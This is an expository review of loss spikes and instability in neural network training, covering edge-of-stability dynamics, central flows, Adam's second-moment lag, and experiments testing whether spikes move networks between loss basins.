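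A real network does not return so completely. The toy valley has only one direction along its floor, and the oscillation undoes all the progress in that direction. A large network has many other directions in which the loss can fall without changing the sharpness, and Damian and colleagues show that training continues to make progress in those. The oscillation in the toy valley also shrinks to less than a hundredth of its starting size, so it takes longer to build up again and the next spike is larger. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles instead settled after a few rounds into a steady oscillation of size δ.

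Li and colleagues found valleys of the same shape in a small tanh network fitted to a curve, a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, and a VGG network trained on 1,024. For each network, they mapped the loss over a plane that contained over 98% of the variance in the weights' movement. The downhill direction led towards sharper regions from points low in the valley, and towards flatter regions from points high on its sides.

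They also asked why the loss falls so much faster after a spike than it did from the same height early in training. In the tanh network, they compared the outputs at the peak of a spike with the outputs after recovery. The difference was mostly low-frequency, so the fitted curve was off in a broad, smooth way rather than in its fine detail. It was more low-frequency than the difference between the recovered network and an early one with the same loss, or than the effect of random weight changes of the same size. Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies first and quickly, which would explain the fast recovery.

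Another of their experiments suggests that swings in the steepest direction matter little for generalization. They took a tanh network that generalized poorly and trained it further on the test data. They then applied the resulting change in the weights to the original network one direction at a time, starting with the steepest. The first few directions hardly affected the test loss, and most of the improvement came from flatter ones. If this holds more widely, a spike could raise the training loss a great deal but barely change the part of the network that determines how well it generalizes. However, the experiment used a network with one hidden layer and a simple curve-fitting task.

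### The smooth path underneath

According to Damian and colleagues, gradient descent at the edge of stability follows the path of a constrained method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. At each step, this method removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness further. They compared the two methods on a fully connected network and a convolutional one, both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer transformer trained to judge the sentiment of sentences. In all three, gradient descent stayed close to the constrained path throughout training.

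Their analysis covers a single unstable direction. With several, the oscillations interact and become much more chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, get around this by giving up on predicting each swing and averaging over many of them. The average of x is zero, so the sideways motion drops out, but the average of x², written σ², does not. The averaged weights w then move according to

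dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Cohen, Damian and colleagues find σ² from the observation that the sharpness stays at the threshold. This happens only if α − βσ²/2 is zero, so σ² = 2α/β, which is the square of δ. Putting this value into the equation removes exactly the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness, and the result is a continuous version of the constrained path. With several unstable directions, σ² becomes a matrix, and its entries are determined by the condition that no curvature may rise above 2/η. They call the resulting path a central flow.

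Tests of the central flow covered six architectures, including a vision transformer and two kinds of recurrent model, and used small datasets because the flow takes a lot of computation. In one vision transformer run, the first direction reached the threshold around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and, while three directions were unstable, the average size of the oscillation in each.

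Central flows also explain how training can make progress while the loss rises and falls. The measured loss is the loss on the valley floor plus the height of the weights above the floor. On average, this height equals the total variance of the oscillation divided by η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the floor loss never rises along the flow, so training may not have lost any progress when the measured loss rises.

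If the weights follow the central flow, their averaged positions before and after an instability are in the same valley, in the precise sense that the flow connects them by a path on which the loss never rises. The straight line between them may still cross a hump where the valley bends.

The flow is only an approximation, and its derivation is informal. Cohen, Damian and colleagues report that it becomes less accurate at large learning rates and in networks with ReLU units, and that very large spikes can push the real weights off the predicted path. Errors from spikes and from higher-order terms seem more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. Very large learning rates sometimes make a real run diverge partway through, which never happens to the flow. The evidence for this view is therefore strongest for small, regular oscillations and weakest for the large spikes that would be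 most likely to move a network to a different valley.

### Why training reaches the threshold

Self-stabilization explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η but assumes that it rises that far. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* criticizes earlier work, including that of Damian and colleagues, for this assumption. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) offers a partial answer that doesn't assume progressive sharpening.

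Let d be one step of gradient descent and r the average curvature along it, weighted towards the start of the step. The slope lowers the loss by ‖d‖²/η and the curvature adds back r‖d‖²/2, so the step changes the loss by exactly

−½‖d‖²(2/η − r).

Litman adds this up over the whole run. The total can't exceed the finite amount by which the loss can fall. So if the sum of the squared step lengths keeps growing, some steps must have a curvature close to or above 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, 2/η is 200. If the loss can fall by at most 2, then once the squared step lengths add up to 0.4, at least one step must have had a curvature of 190 or more.

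The argument works from any starting point, but if a run converges smoothly, its steps shrink, the sum stays finite, and the curvature may never get near the threshold. Litman also notes that the result doesn't predict how long training stays there, and that it requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU networks.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that progressive sharpening occurs in one very small ReLU model. From suitable starting points, the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. In this model, it rises because some training examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, where the logistic loss curves most. It is still unclear why large networks sharpen as much as they do.

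### Training with small batches

Almost all of this work uses the full training set at every step. With SGD, Cohen and colleagues found no fixed value at which the sharpness reliably settles. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) argues that the sharpness of the full loss can be misleading with SGD and that a test of stability should account for the batches. Zhu and colleagues' finding that each batch has its own critical learning rate is consistent with this.

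Some evidence suggests that the same feedback operates in SGD. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Jastrzębski and colleagues ran SGD but removed all movement in the steepest direction. The sharpness then rose more than usual, as expected if that movement normally holds it down. But batch noise may also lower curvature through a separate mechanism. Damian and colleagues suggest that it acts on something closer to the sum of the curvatures in all directions than on the largest one. In that case, SGD could drift towards flatter regions without any instability, and a fall in sharpness would not show that a spike caused it.

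### How small returns can add up

The main objection to this view comes from its proponents' own experiments. At the edge of stability, gradient descent loses part of its gradient at every step, so it moves in a slightly different direction from gradient flow. In the runs by Damian and colleagues, the distance between the two paths grew at a steady rate. Each swing returns the weights to the centre of the oscillation, but that centre follows a different path from the one small steps would take.

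The two paths can also produce networks that behave differently. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and full-batch gradient descent. When the sharpness first reached the threshold, they split the run in two. One copy kept the same learning rate, so it stayed at the edge. The other used half the rate, which doubled its threshold and made it stable again for a while. They compared the copies at equal values of steps times learning rate, and followed four groups of 50 training examples.

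The copy at the edge fitted unusual images and typical images with wrong labels faster, but it was slower on typical images with correct labels and on images close to the boundary between the classes. Kwag and colleagues had made the unusual images artificially, by shifting them all in one shared direction, away from the other class. When they shifted the images equally far in random directions instead, most of the difference between the copies disappeared. So being unusual wasn't enough for the images to benefit, and as a group they also had to pull the weights in the steepest direction.

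Halving the learning rate changes more than the stability threshold, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the oscillation. But Cohen and colleagues found that many networks follow nearly the same path at any stable learning rate, so the oscillation is the most likely cause. Kwag and colleagues found similar trade-offs with other architectures and optimizers, though the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. With cross-entropy loss, only the wrongly labelled images benefited, because the gradient from the unusual images shrank once the network had learned them.

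Li and colleagues also have a result that fits poorly with the idea that the network simply returns to where it was before the spike. They trained a network with 500 ReLU neurons twice from the same initial weights, once at a low learning rate and once at a higher one that caused a spike. Without the spike, the weights stayed near their starting values. With the spike, the neurons' input weights gathered in a few shared directions, so the network behaved like a smaller one, and the fitted curve was smoother. Because the learning rates differed throughout, the experiment can't show how much of this was due to the spike.

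The theory guarantees little about where training ends. The theorem by Damian and colleagues covers a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α), which is the time scale of a single cycle, not a whole run. They aimed to predict the path over that time and did not prove that training converges to a solution of the constrained problem. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η, but only for a simple function built for the purpose. Even a similar proof for real networks would leave many possible endpoints, because a bound on sharpness doesn't determine a single solution.

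Suppose a run reaches the threshold when its loss is 0.5, and a central flow approximates its path well from then on. The loss never rises along the central flow or along gradient flow from the same point. Going back up one path and down the other connects their endpoints without the loss exceeding 0.5. If the run reaches the threshold late, when the loss is already close to zero, the two endpoints must therefore lie in the same low-loss valley. If it reaches the threshold early, they may lie in different valleys, even though neither path crossed a ridge.

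At practical learning rates, networks probably often reach the threshold early. For the VGG network at a learning rate of 0.16, the threshold is 12.5, only about twice the initial sharpness, whereas with very small steps the sharpness rises above 2,000. Oscillation while the loss is still high could therefore affect which valley the network ends up in. By the time of a single late spike, however, the weights are already low in a valley, and the spike leaves them there if they stay near the central flow.

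## The view that spikes are faults of the optimizer

A third view is that many spikes come from the optimizer, especially Adam, which has long been the standard choice for language models. Adam sets the length of each step from an average of past gradients, which can be out of date. After a long stretch of small gradients, the steps can become too long for the curvature even if the curvature hasn't changed. Slingshots and the loss spikes of language models both occur under Adam-type optimizers, so this view could explain them. It can't explain the original catapult or the edge of stability under plain gradient descent, which keeps no such average.

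### How Adam sets the length of a step

For each weight w, Adam keeps two running averages. If g is the current gradient, one step computes

m_new = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v_new = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w_new = w − η m_new/(√v_new + ε).

The first average, m, is a form of momentum, and the second, v, is the second-moment estimate. The small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training. With the default values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m averages over roughly the last ten steps and v over roughly the last thousand.

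If a weight's gradient stays at 1 for a long time, m and √v both settle at 1 and every step has length η. If the gradient then drops to almost zero, v shrinks by 0.1% per step and the effective learning rate, η/√v, slowly rises. It doubles when v falls to a quarter of its earlier value, which takes ln 4/ln(1/0.999), or 1,386 steps. After about 4,600 steps, it has grown tenfold.

If the gradient returns to 1 and stays there, m recovers much faster than v. The step length grows for 18 iterations, to about five times normal, before v catches up. With β₂ = 0.95, v would recover almost as fast as m, so the step length would never exceed 1.1 times normal, however long the quiet phase had lasted.

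### A spike on a parabola

The best argument for this view is that Adam produces spikes even on the parabola ½x², which has the same curvature everywhere and only one minimum. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Adam without momentum, provided β₂ is close enough to 1 for the starting point and learning rate. The gradient is x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − η/√v. Here is a run that starts from x = 1 and v = 1 with η = 0.5, and with β₂ at only 0.8 to keep it short.

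| Step | Size of x | √v | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.00004 | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| 14 | 0.00000002 | 0.24 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 0.0000005 | 0.13 | 3.99 |
| 26 | 0.003 | 0.064 | 7.80 |
| 28 | 0.16 | 0.052 | 9.59 |
| 29 | 1.37 | 0.085 | 5.88 |
| 30 | 6.67 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 31 | 1.25 | 3.03 | 0.16 |

Plain gradient descent at this learning rate would halve x at every step. Under Adam, the effective learning rate passes 2 at step 14, and from then on each step overshoots by more than the last. But x is so small by then that the loss stays close to zero for another dozen steps. Meanwhile v keeps shrinking, because it still consists almost entirely of old gradients. By step 28, one step multiplies x by −8.6. The gradient is then large enough to increase v, and the loss peaks at 44 times its starting value before falling again.

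Adam recovers because its steps become shorter, and it then heads back to the same minimum.

Bai and colleagues call the phase in which v shrinks while the gradient grows "decoupling". In a run with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the instability began at step 782, but v started to rise only at step 845. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v tracked the gradient, and the loss oscillated at the edge of stability instead of spiking. They also checked that the spikes did not come from rounding errors, which may start slingshots through softmax collapse and can make language models diverge at low precision. When they raised ε to 0.001, which limits the effective learning rate, the loss fell to 10⁻³⁰⁰ without a spike.

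### Adam's stability threshold

In a network with many weights, each weight has its own v, so there is no single effective learning rate to compare with the curvature. The usual solution is to rescale the Hessian H instead. The preconditioned Hessian is

diag(1/(√v + ε)) H,

that is, the Hessian with each row divided by the √v + ε of the corresponding weight. Its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. For a single weight with curvature a, this is about a/√v, so it rises whenever v falls.

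According to Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Adam becomes unstable when the preconditioned sharpness exceeds

(2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η),

which is 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. The common form of momentum, with its threshold of (2 + 2β)/η, adds the whole new gradient at each step. Adam's m takes in only a tenth of it, which makes the threshold ten times higher.

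Other sources give Adam's threshold as 2/η. Bai and colleagues, for example, account for momentum by multiplying the preconditioned Hessian by (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), which is 1/19 for β₁ = 0.9. Their threshold of 2/η is therefore equivalent to 38/η without that factor. On the parabola with β₁ = 0.9, they found that the effective learning rate was close to 38 just before each spike, whatever learning rate they had set.

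The formula treats v as constant, which is only roughly true over a few steps. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the formula still describes real training. In several image classifiers trained with full-batch Adam, the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. With seven other adaptive optimizers or variants of Adam, it also settled at or just above each optimizer's threshold.

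However, the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising. Under plain gradient descent, self-stabilization pushes the weights away from regions that are too sharp. Under Adam, a larger gradient also raises v, which shortens the steps, so the weights can move into sharper regions. Recovering from a catapult therefore requires reaching a flatter region, but recovering from a spike under Adam does not.

### Predicting spikes in networks

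As under plain gradient descent, the loss doesn't rise as soon as the preconditioned sharpness passes the threshold. Bai and colleagues therefore measure gᵀHg/‖g‖², the curvature along the gradient g. By Litman's formula, a step of gradient descent raises the loss if the average curvature along the step exceeds 2/η. For Adam, they replace the Hessian H with its preconditioned version. This replacement is an analogy, because Adam doesn't move exactly along the gradient, so the measure has to be tested in experiments.

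The first test used a small network fitted to a curve. The preconditioned sharpness exceeded the threshold ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient was also above the threshold. In a wider network with 50 inputs, the ordinary sharpness soon levelled off while the preconditioned sharpness kept rising as v fell. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold at step 179, and the loss spiked at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too.

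The spike did not occur in a second run of the wider network, in which ε was raised to 0.1 at step 184. A larger ε shortens the steps, which would stop an instability from any cause, so this result alone doesn't show that v caused the spike. Better evidence is that the sharpness stayed level, which leaves the falling v as the main change before the spike.

They then trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on synthetic reasoning problems. The loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and some of the attention weights shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. Small batches made the curvature measure noisy, so Bai and colleagues took its lowest value over three consecutive steps. This minimum exceeded the threshold at all seven spikes and at no other time. But calculating it requires data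 from the next step, so it works better as a diagnosis than as an advance warning.

The largest test by Bai and colleagues was a language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The loss spiked several times with β₂ = 0.999 and less often with 0.9 and 0.85. They show the curvature for one of these spikes, and it exceeded the threshold there too. Together with the results on the parabola, this is strong evidence that a slow second-moment estimate can cause spikes. The evidence is weaker for language models, because changing β₂ changes the whole run, and they say the shape of the loss probably plays a part as well.

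### An earlier account from very large models

Many large language models already use β₂ = 0.95 or lower, where a lag in v can hardly lengthen the steps. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) studied models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters at the same setting. The largest model had many spikes, the 65-billion model had moderate ones, and the two smaller models had none. The largest model recovered from most of its spikes within about a dozen steps without intervention.

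Their explanation depends on ε. During training, the gradients in some early layers become much smaller than ε, so the denominator √v + ε is close to ε and those layers hardly move. Because they hardly move and the batches are very large, their gradients are almost the same at every step. The rest of the network keeps changing, until one of these layers is no longer suitable for a new batch and its gradient rises above ε.

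If a weight's gradient has long been 10⁻¹⁰ and ε = 10⁻⁸, its steps have about 1% of the full length η. If a single batch then produces a gradient of 10⁻⁷, which is still tiny, the next step has about 31% of the full length. When this happens to a whole layer, all its weights suddenly move. Molybog and colleagues argue that after a long run of nearly identical gradients, Adam moves all of these weights by about the same amount, and the gradient determines only the sign. In a very large network, such a step is almost unrelated to the direction in which the loss falls. It makes the next gradients larger, which brings the layer's steps closer to full length and makes the gradients larger again. Eventually the gradients vary enough from step to step that the updates become normal again.

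Two observations support this account. In the largest model, the gradients of the early layers grew one step before the loss did. The abnormal pattern of updates, in which most weights in a layer move up or down by the same amount, appeared in some layers of the larger models but not in the two models that had no spikes. However, the larger models were also deeper and mostly used larger batches, so size alone may not explain the difference. Molybog and colleagues blame Adam because it was the only thing that all the large training runs they knew of had in common. They say that confirming this would require a comparison with SGD.

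When the loss spiked while Chowdhery and colleagues were training PaLM, a large language model by Google, they went back about 100 steps and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The spike did not recur, and the skipped batches caused no spike when they used them later. The spike therefore depended on the state of the training run as well as the data. But that state includes both the weights and Adam's averages, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the run vulnerable.

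The two accounts lead to opposite advice about ε. Bai and colleagues suppress spikes by raising it, which limits how large the effective learning rate can become. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it, or even setting it to zero, so that no layer's steps shrink to almost nothing. Both could be right about different spikes. In that case, "optimizer fault" covers at least two mechanisms, and a remedy for one might not help with the other.

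### The stability phase diagram

If v alone explained the spikes, the parabola should predict which settings of β₁ and β₂ produce them in a network. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Quadratic Loss* by mapping where spikes occur across many pairs of settings, for the parabola and for six small models: two transformers for arithmetic modulo 53, a transformer that predicts the next character of Shakespeare, two image classifiers and an autoencoder.

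In each case, for a given β₁, spikes occur only when β₂ is above a boundary value. The boundary is roughly 1 − β₂ = 15.6(1 − β₁)³·⁰⁷ for the parabola and 1 − β₂ = 2.21(1 − β₁)⁰·⁹² for a transformer trained on modular division. At β₁ = 0.9, this puts the boundary at a β₂ of about 0.99 for the parabola and about 0.73 for the transformer, which did spike at β₂ = 0.95. The transformer's boundary is nearly linear in 1 − β₁, as are those of the other five models.

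The shape of the loss makes a large difference. Tang and colleagues reproduced a nearly linear boundary with losses that rise more steeply than a parabola, such as |x|³ or |x|⁸. They then looked for such steep sections in the networks' losses by freezing the weights just before a spike and computing the loss along the gradient, rescaled by Adam's √v. Close to the minimum, the loss was roughly a parabola. A little farther out, it rose as steeply as the 6th to 11th power of the distance, depending on the model, and beyond that it flattened. They call the inner part the core and the steep part the wall.

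Cross-entropy loss produces this shape in a very confident network. If the correct answer leads an incorrect one by a margin m, that pair contributes about e^(−m) to the loss. If moving the weights by s reduces the margin by a·s, the contribution is multiplied by e^(a·s). When the margin is very sensitive to the weights, a is large, so the loss can grow exponentially over a tiny movement.

Slices at three moments of one spike in the modular division model show what happens to the core:

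| Moment | Step | Loss | Distance from the minimum to the wall | Typical update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet phase | 28,600 | 0.0000068 | 7 to 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Just before the spike | 37,210 | 0.000000089 | 2.2 to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Peak | 37,220 | 2.0 | No core or wall left | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the quiet phase, a typical update is less than a thousandth of the length needed to reach the wall, but just before the spike it is long enough to cross the whole core. The unit of distance changes with v, so comparing the update with the core at one moment is more reliable than comparing distances across moments. Still, the slices suggest that a spike starts when the updates and the core become similar in size, a condition that depends on both Adam and the loss.

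The slices run along the rescaled gradient at a single set of weights, so they don't measure a barrier or show whether the network changed basin. They also come from a small model whose training loss was almost zero. A language model in pretraining never gets near zero loss, so its core may not narrow in the same way.

The phase diagram also complicates the advice to lower β₂. Among the settings that produced spikes, the spikes tended to be closer together at lower values of β₂. A moderate reduction could therefore make spikes more frequent, although Bai and colleagues saw fewer when they lowered β₂ in their 187-million-parameter model.

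### One trigger, four outcomes

Bai and colleagues also looked at how spikes affect generalization. They trained transformers with full-batch Adam to find certain marked items in sequences, using 1,800 sequences for training and 200 for testing. They sorted the spikes into four classes:

| Class | Before the spike | After the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Training and test loss both falling | Both resume their fall |
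| Benign | Training loss very low, test loss high | Test loss falls rapidly |
| Malignant | Both low | Training loss keeps falling, test loss levels off |
| Catastrophic | Both low | Neither recovers |

In all four classes, the curvature along the gradient exceeded the same threshold just before the loss rose. The trigger therefore doesn't determine the outcome, and Bai and colleagues say they cannot yet predict which class a spike will belong to. Molybog and colleagues' theory also doesn't explain why the loss sometimes fails to come back down, though they suspect that the early layers change more drastically in those cases.

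Bai and colleagues suggest that spikes may be transitions between basins, but they did not test this by interpolating between the weights before and after a spike. The benign and malignant cases don't settle the question either, because drifting along a valley can also change the test loss, and the examples don't show how the test loss would have changed without the spike.

In Farid's single-weight loss, (u² − 1)²/4, which has minima at 1 and −1, the same fault can lead to either result. Suppose Adam runs without momentum, with β₂ = 0.999 and η = 0.05, and the weight has been at u = 1 for so long that v is practically zero. One unusual batch then produces a small gradient. Because v becomes a thousandth of the gradient's square, the step has length η/√0.001, or about 1.58, however small the gradient is. After this batch, the weight follows the ordinary gradient again.

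If the unusual gradient is positive, the weight jumps across the ridge at 0 to −0.58. The next step takes it to −2.16, where the loss is 3.4, and it then settles at −1. If the gradient is negative, the weight jumps to 2.58, where the loss is higher, at 8.0, but the next step returns it to 1, where it started.

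## Is there a barrier between the weights before and after?

If an instability carries a network into another basin, the loss should rise along the straight line between the settled weights before and after it. If the weights only swing around a centre, there should be little or no barrier. A fault in the optimizer can produce either outcome, as the jumps from u = 1 showed. Whether a barrier exists therefore has to be measured, and the result depends a good deal on the method.

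### What a fair test needs

Both endpoints have to be settled weights. If we looked for the jump in Farid's single-weight loss by comparing the start, u = 1, with the peak of the spike, u = −2.16, we would measure a barrier of zero. The loss is 3.4 at the peak but only 0.25 at the ridge, u = 0, so the ridge lies far below the straight line between the losses at the two endpoints. Comparing u = 1 with the final position, u = −1, gives the correct barrier of 0.25.

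The test also needs a control run that starts from the same saved state, including the optimizer's running averages, and trains for the same number of steps without the instability. Ordinary training can also produce a barrier on the straight line between two sets of weights, because it moves the weights along curved valleys. Early in training, giving two copies of a network the same data in a different order is enough to create a barrier between them. A barrier between the weights before and after the instability is therefore weak evidence that the instability caused it, unless the control run has no barrier. No control is perfect, because preventing the instability means changing something else, usually the learning rate.

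The test should also match the neurons of the two networks, because ordering them differently can create a barrier. This matters less within a single run, where the neurons usually stay in the same order. Differences in scale can also create a barrier, as between (4, 1/4) and (1, 1) in the two-weight network, and rescaling one network to match the other removes it.

Batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, rescales each neuron's activity using its mean and spread. These come from the current batch during training and from stored averages afterwards. A network halfway along the line between the two sets of weights has different activities from the networks at either end, so a fair test recomputes the averages for that network. Kiss and colleagues recount that an early method of matching neurons removed barriers only in very wide networks with layer normalization, which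 stores no averages. Later work extended the result to networks with batch normalization.

Finally, a barrier doesn't show that the function has changed, so the test should also compare predictions on new inputs. The studies below each meet some of these requirements, and most disturb training deliberately instead of waiting for a spike.

### Raising the learning rate after convergence

The most direct test uses a sudden increase in the learning rate. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024), Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at one constant learning rate and then continued at another. They built the network so that multiplying its weights by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged, and they kept the length of the weight vector fixed. This rules out barriers due to the scale of the weights and keeps the effect of a given learning rate the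 same throughout training.

Constant learning rates then fall into three regimes. In regime 1, training converges to a minimum. In regime 2, the loss levels off above zero and fluctuates. In regime 3, the network never does better than random guessing. Sadrtdinov and colleagues divide regime 2 into a lower part, 2A, just above the highest rate that still converges, and an upper part, 2B.

They made three more networks from each network trained this way. They trained one copy at a low learning rate and another at the highest rate they used for this stage, which still allowed convergence. For the third, they kept the original rate and averaged the weights of five checkpoints. They then measured the error barrier between these networks, subtracting the interpolated value, and the angle between their weight vectors. Two unrelated networks are typically about 90 degrees apart.

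After a network had converged at a very low learning rate, one copy continued training at a low rate and another switched to a high rate, both from the same weights. The low-rate copy, which serves as the control, hardly moved and stayed in its minimum. The high-rate copy ended far away in angle and had better test accuracy, with a high error barrier between the two copies. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the move to a catapult and conclude that raising the learning rate can move a network out of its minimum.

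The network most likely moved because of the instability, not because it trained for a long time with larger steps. Copies of a network first trained in 2A stayed close in angle and linearly connected whether they continued at the low rate or the high one. Even the high rate was a reduction for these networks, so it would not have destabilized them. The barrier appeared only when the new rate was far above the one at which the network had settled. This is not a perfect control, because the two starting points differ in other ways.

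The result was weaker in ordinary training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a standard ResNet-18 with momentum, weight decay, randomly altered images and no constraint on the length of the weights. The barriers were small after the learning rate jumped from its lowest values, and networks from the rest of regime 1 stayed connected. The altered images are harder to fit, so these networks had not fully converged at low rates and the jump did not start from a true minimum.

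A loss barrier on the straight line between the weights before and after doesn't show whether the network moved to another valley or to a distant part of the same one. Accuracy doesn't show this either. The network that jumped was no more accurate than one trained from scratch at the higher learning rate, so it seems to have reached the kind of solution that training at that rate normally produces.

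### Bouncing without leaving

The networks from 2A are also relevant to the view that oscillation leaves a network in its valley. Their loss fluctuated well above its minimum throughout the first phase, yet copies of them reached equally good solutions at any of the later learning rates. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found no solutions as good by training at a constant rate in regime 1, and they suggest that the network bounces between the walls of a bowl whose floor is a single basin of good solutions.

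The two copies start from the same weights, so their agreement shows only that descending from that point leads to one basin. The averaged network is better evidence about the bouncing itself, because its five checkpoints come from continued training at the original learning rate. It was farther from the two copies but still mostly connected to them, although this connection could break on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. At least in the simpler task, bouncing over several checkpoints did not seem to take the network out of its basin.

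In regime 2B, where the loss stays higher, the angle between the copies grew with the first learning rate, and barriers in training error appeared between them. In regime 3, both the angles and the barriers approached the values for unrelated networks.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested what the networks had learned. They split each test image into four components, from the constant background colour to the finest detail, and measured accuracy on images containing only one of them. Networks from regime 1 relied on the components about equally, with a slight preference for background colour and coarse patterns. Networks from 2A relied much more on detail of intermediate size, and still did after further training at a low rate. In an artificial task with 16 features, each sufficient for the correct answer, networks from 2A also relied mostly on a few.

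The first learning rate therefore affects how the network classifies images, as well as where its weights end up. But these tests compare whole training histories, so they don't show that a single jump from a low rate to a high one changes the features a network uses.

### Spikes that repeat under weight decay

Some networks destabilize repeatedly at a constant learning rate. In *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) traced such a cycle to the combination of batch normalization and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

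Batch normalization makes the output independent of the length of the weights that feed into it. The gradient is therefore always at right angles to the weight vector w, so a gradient step can only lengthen it. Weight decay shortens it. If c is the strength of the weight decay and g is the length the gradient would have if w were rescaled to length 1, one step gives

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηc)²‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖².

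Only the direction of w affects the output. How far a step turns w depends on the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², so w turns faster when it is shorter. Gradient steps lengthen w and weight decay, with coefficient c, shrinks it. The two effects balance when ‖w‖² is about g√(η/2c), so the balance point changes with the gradient size g.

Each cycle has three phases. The loss is high at first, so g is large and the weights lengthen, which lowers the effective learning rate. Once the network fits its training data, g becomes small and weight decay shortens the weights. This raises the effective learning rate until a few large steps move the network out of the low-loss region. The gradients grow again and lengthen the weights, which makes the steps small enough for training to recover, and a new cycle begins.

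The shrinking phase is slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, ‖w‖² falls by 0.002% per step when the gradient is negligible. It halves in about 34,700 steps, or about 89 epochs at the 391 steps per epoch that Lobacheva and colleagues used, and this doubles the effective learning rate. At these settings, one of their networks destabilized at epoch 200.

They confirmed the mechanism by fixing the length of the weights. When they fixed it from the start, training either converged or stayed at a high loss, without cycling. In the run that had destabilized at epoch 200, fixing the length at epoch 150 prevented the cycle, but waiting until epoch 180, when training was already becoming unstable, allowed one rise in the loss and none after that.

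As with the fault in Adam, a slowly shrinking quantity lengthens the steps until they overshoot. But these networks did not return to where they had been. Lobacheva and colleagues compared one well-trained checkpoint with later checkpoints from the same run, using cosine similarity and the error of an ensemble that averages the two networks' predictions. Cosine similarity is 1 for weight vectors with the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Averaging helps only when the two networks make different mistakes, so an ensemble of near-identical networks has the same error as either one.

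Within a cycle, cosine similarity stayed close to 1 and the ensemble was no better than a single network. After the next destabilization, the weights and predictions began to differ from the anchor's, and the difference grew with each further cycle. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the ensemble error soon fell to that of two networks trained from separate random starts. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, cosine similarity fell only to about 0.5, and the ensemble error stayed above that of two independently trained networks. Networks from neighbouring cycles differed substantially but were usually more alike than two independent ones.

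This is strong evidence that a destabilization can lead to a different function. Reordering neurons or rescaling weights could not explain the lower ensemble error, because neither changes a network's predictions. The network also changed little during long stretches of training within a cycle, which is a partial control. However, neither measure shows whether a barrier lies between successive solutions. The network also has to fit the data again from a high loss after each spike, so much of the change may come from this retraining.

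There is also some evidence that the early destabilizations improve generalization. Test error fell after each one and ended lower than in the runs where Lobacheva and colleagues fixed the length of the weights partway through.

The cycle still occurs with momentum, randomly altered training images and trainable weights in every layer, but learning-rate schedules can suppress it. It also often takes far more epochs to begin than people normally use, so most practical training runs probably stop before it starts.

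### Learning-rate restarts

Restarting the learning rate is an older way of disturbing a settled network. In the VGG-16 run by Gotmare and colleagues, the rate decayed from 0.05 to almost zero four times, over 10, 20, 40 and then 80 epochs. The line from epoch 30 to epoch 150 crossed a barrier, as did the line from epoch 70 to epoch 150 described earlier. Gotmare and colleagues did not report a barrier between epochs 30 and 70, although the rate restarted between those points as well. A restart is therefore not always enough to produce a barrier, and the 80 epochs of training after the last restart may have contributed to the two at epoch 150.

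The control run lowered the learning rate in steps and never raised it. Its loss fell almost evenly along the line between the weights at epochs 55 and 165. In the run with restarts, there was a barrier over a shorter interval, from epoch 70 to epoch 150, so time alone doesn't explain it. But the control also used lower rates after epoch 60, so the comparison doesn't show whether the barrier came from the sudden increase or from the longer training at higher rates.

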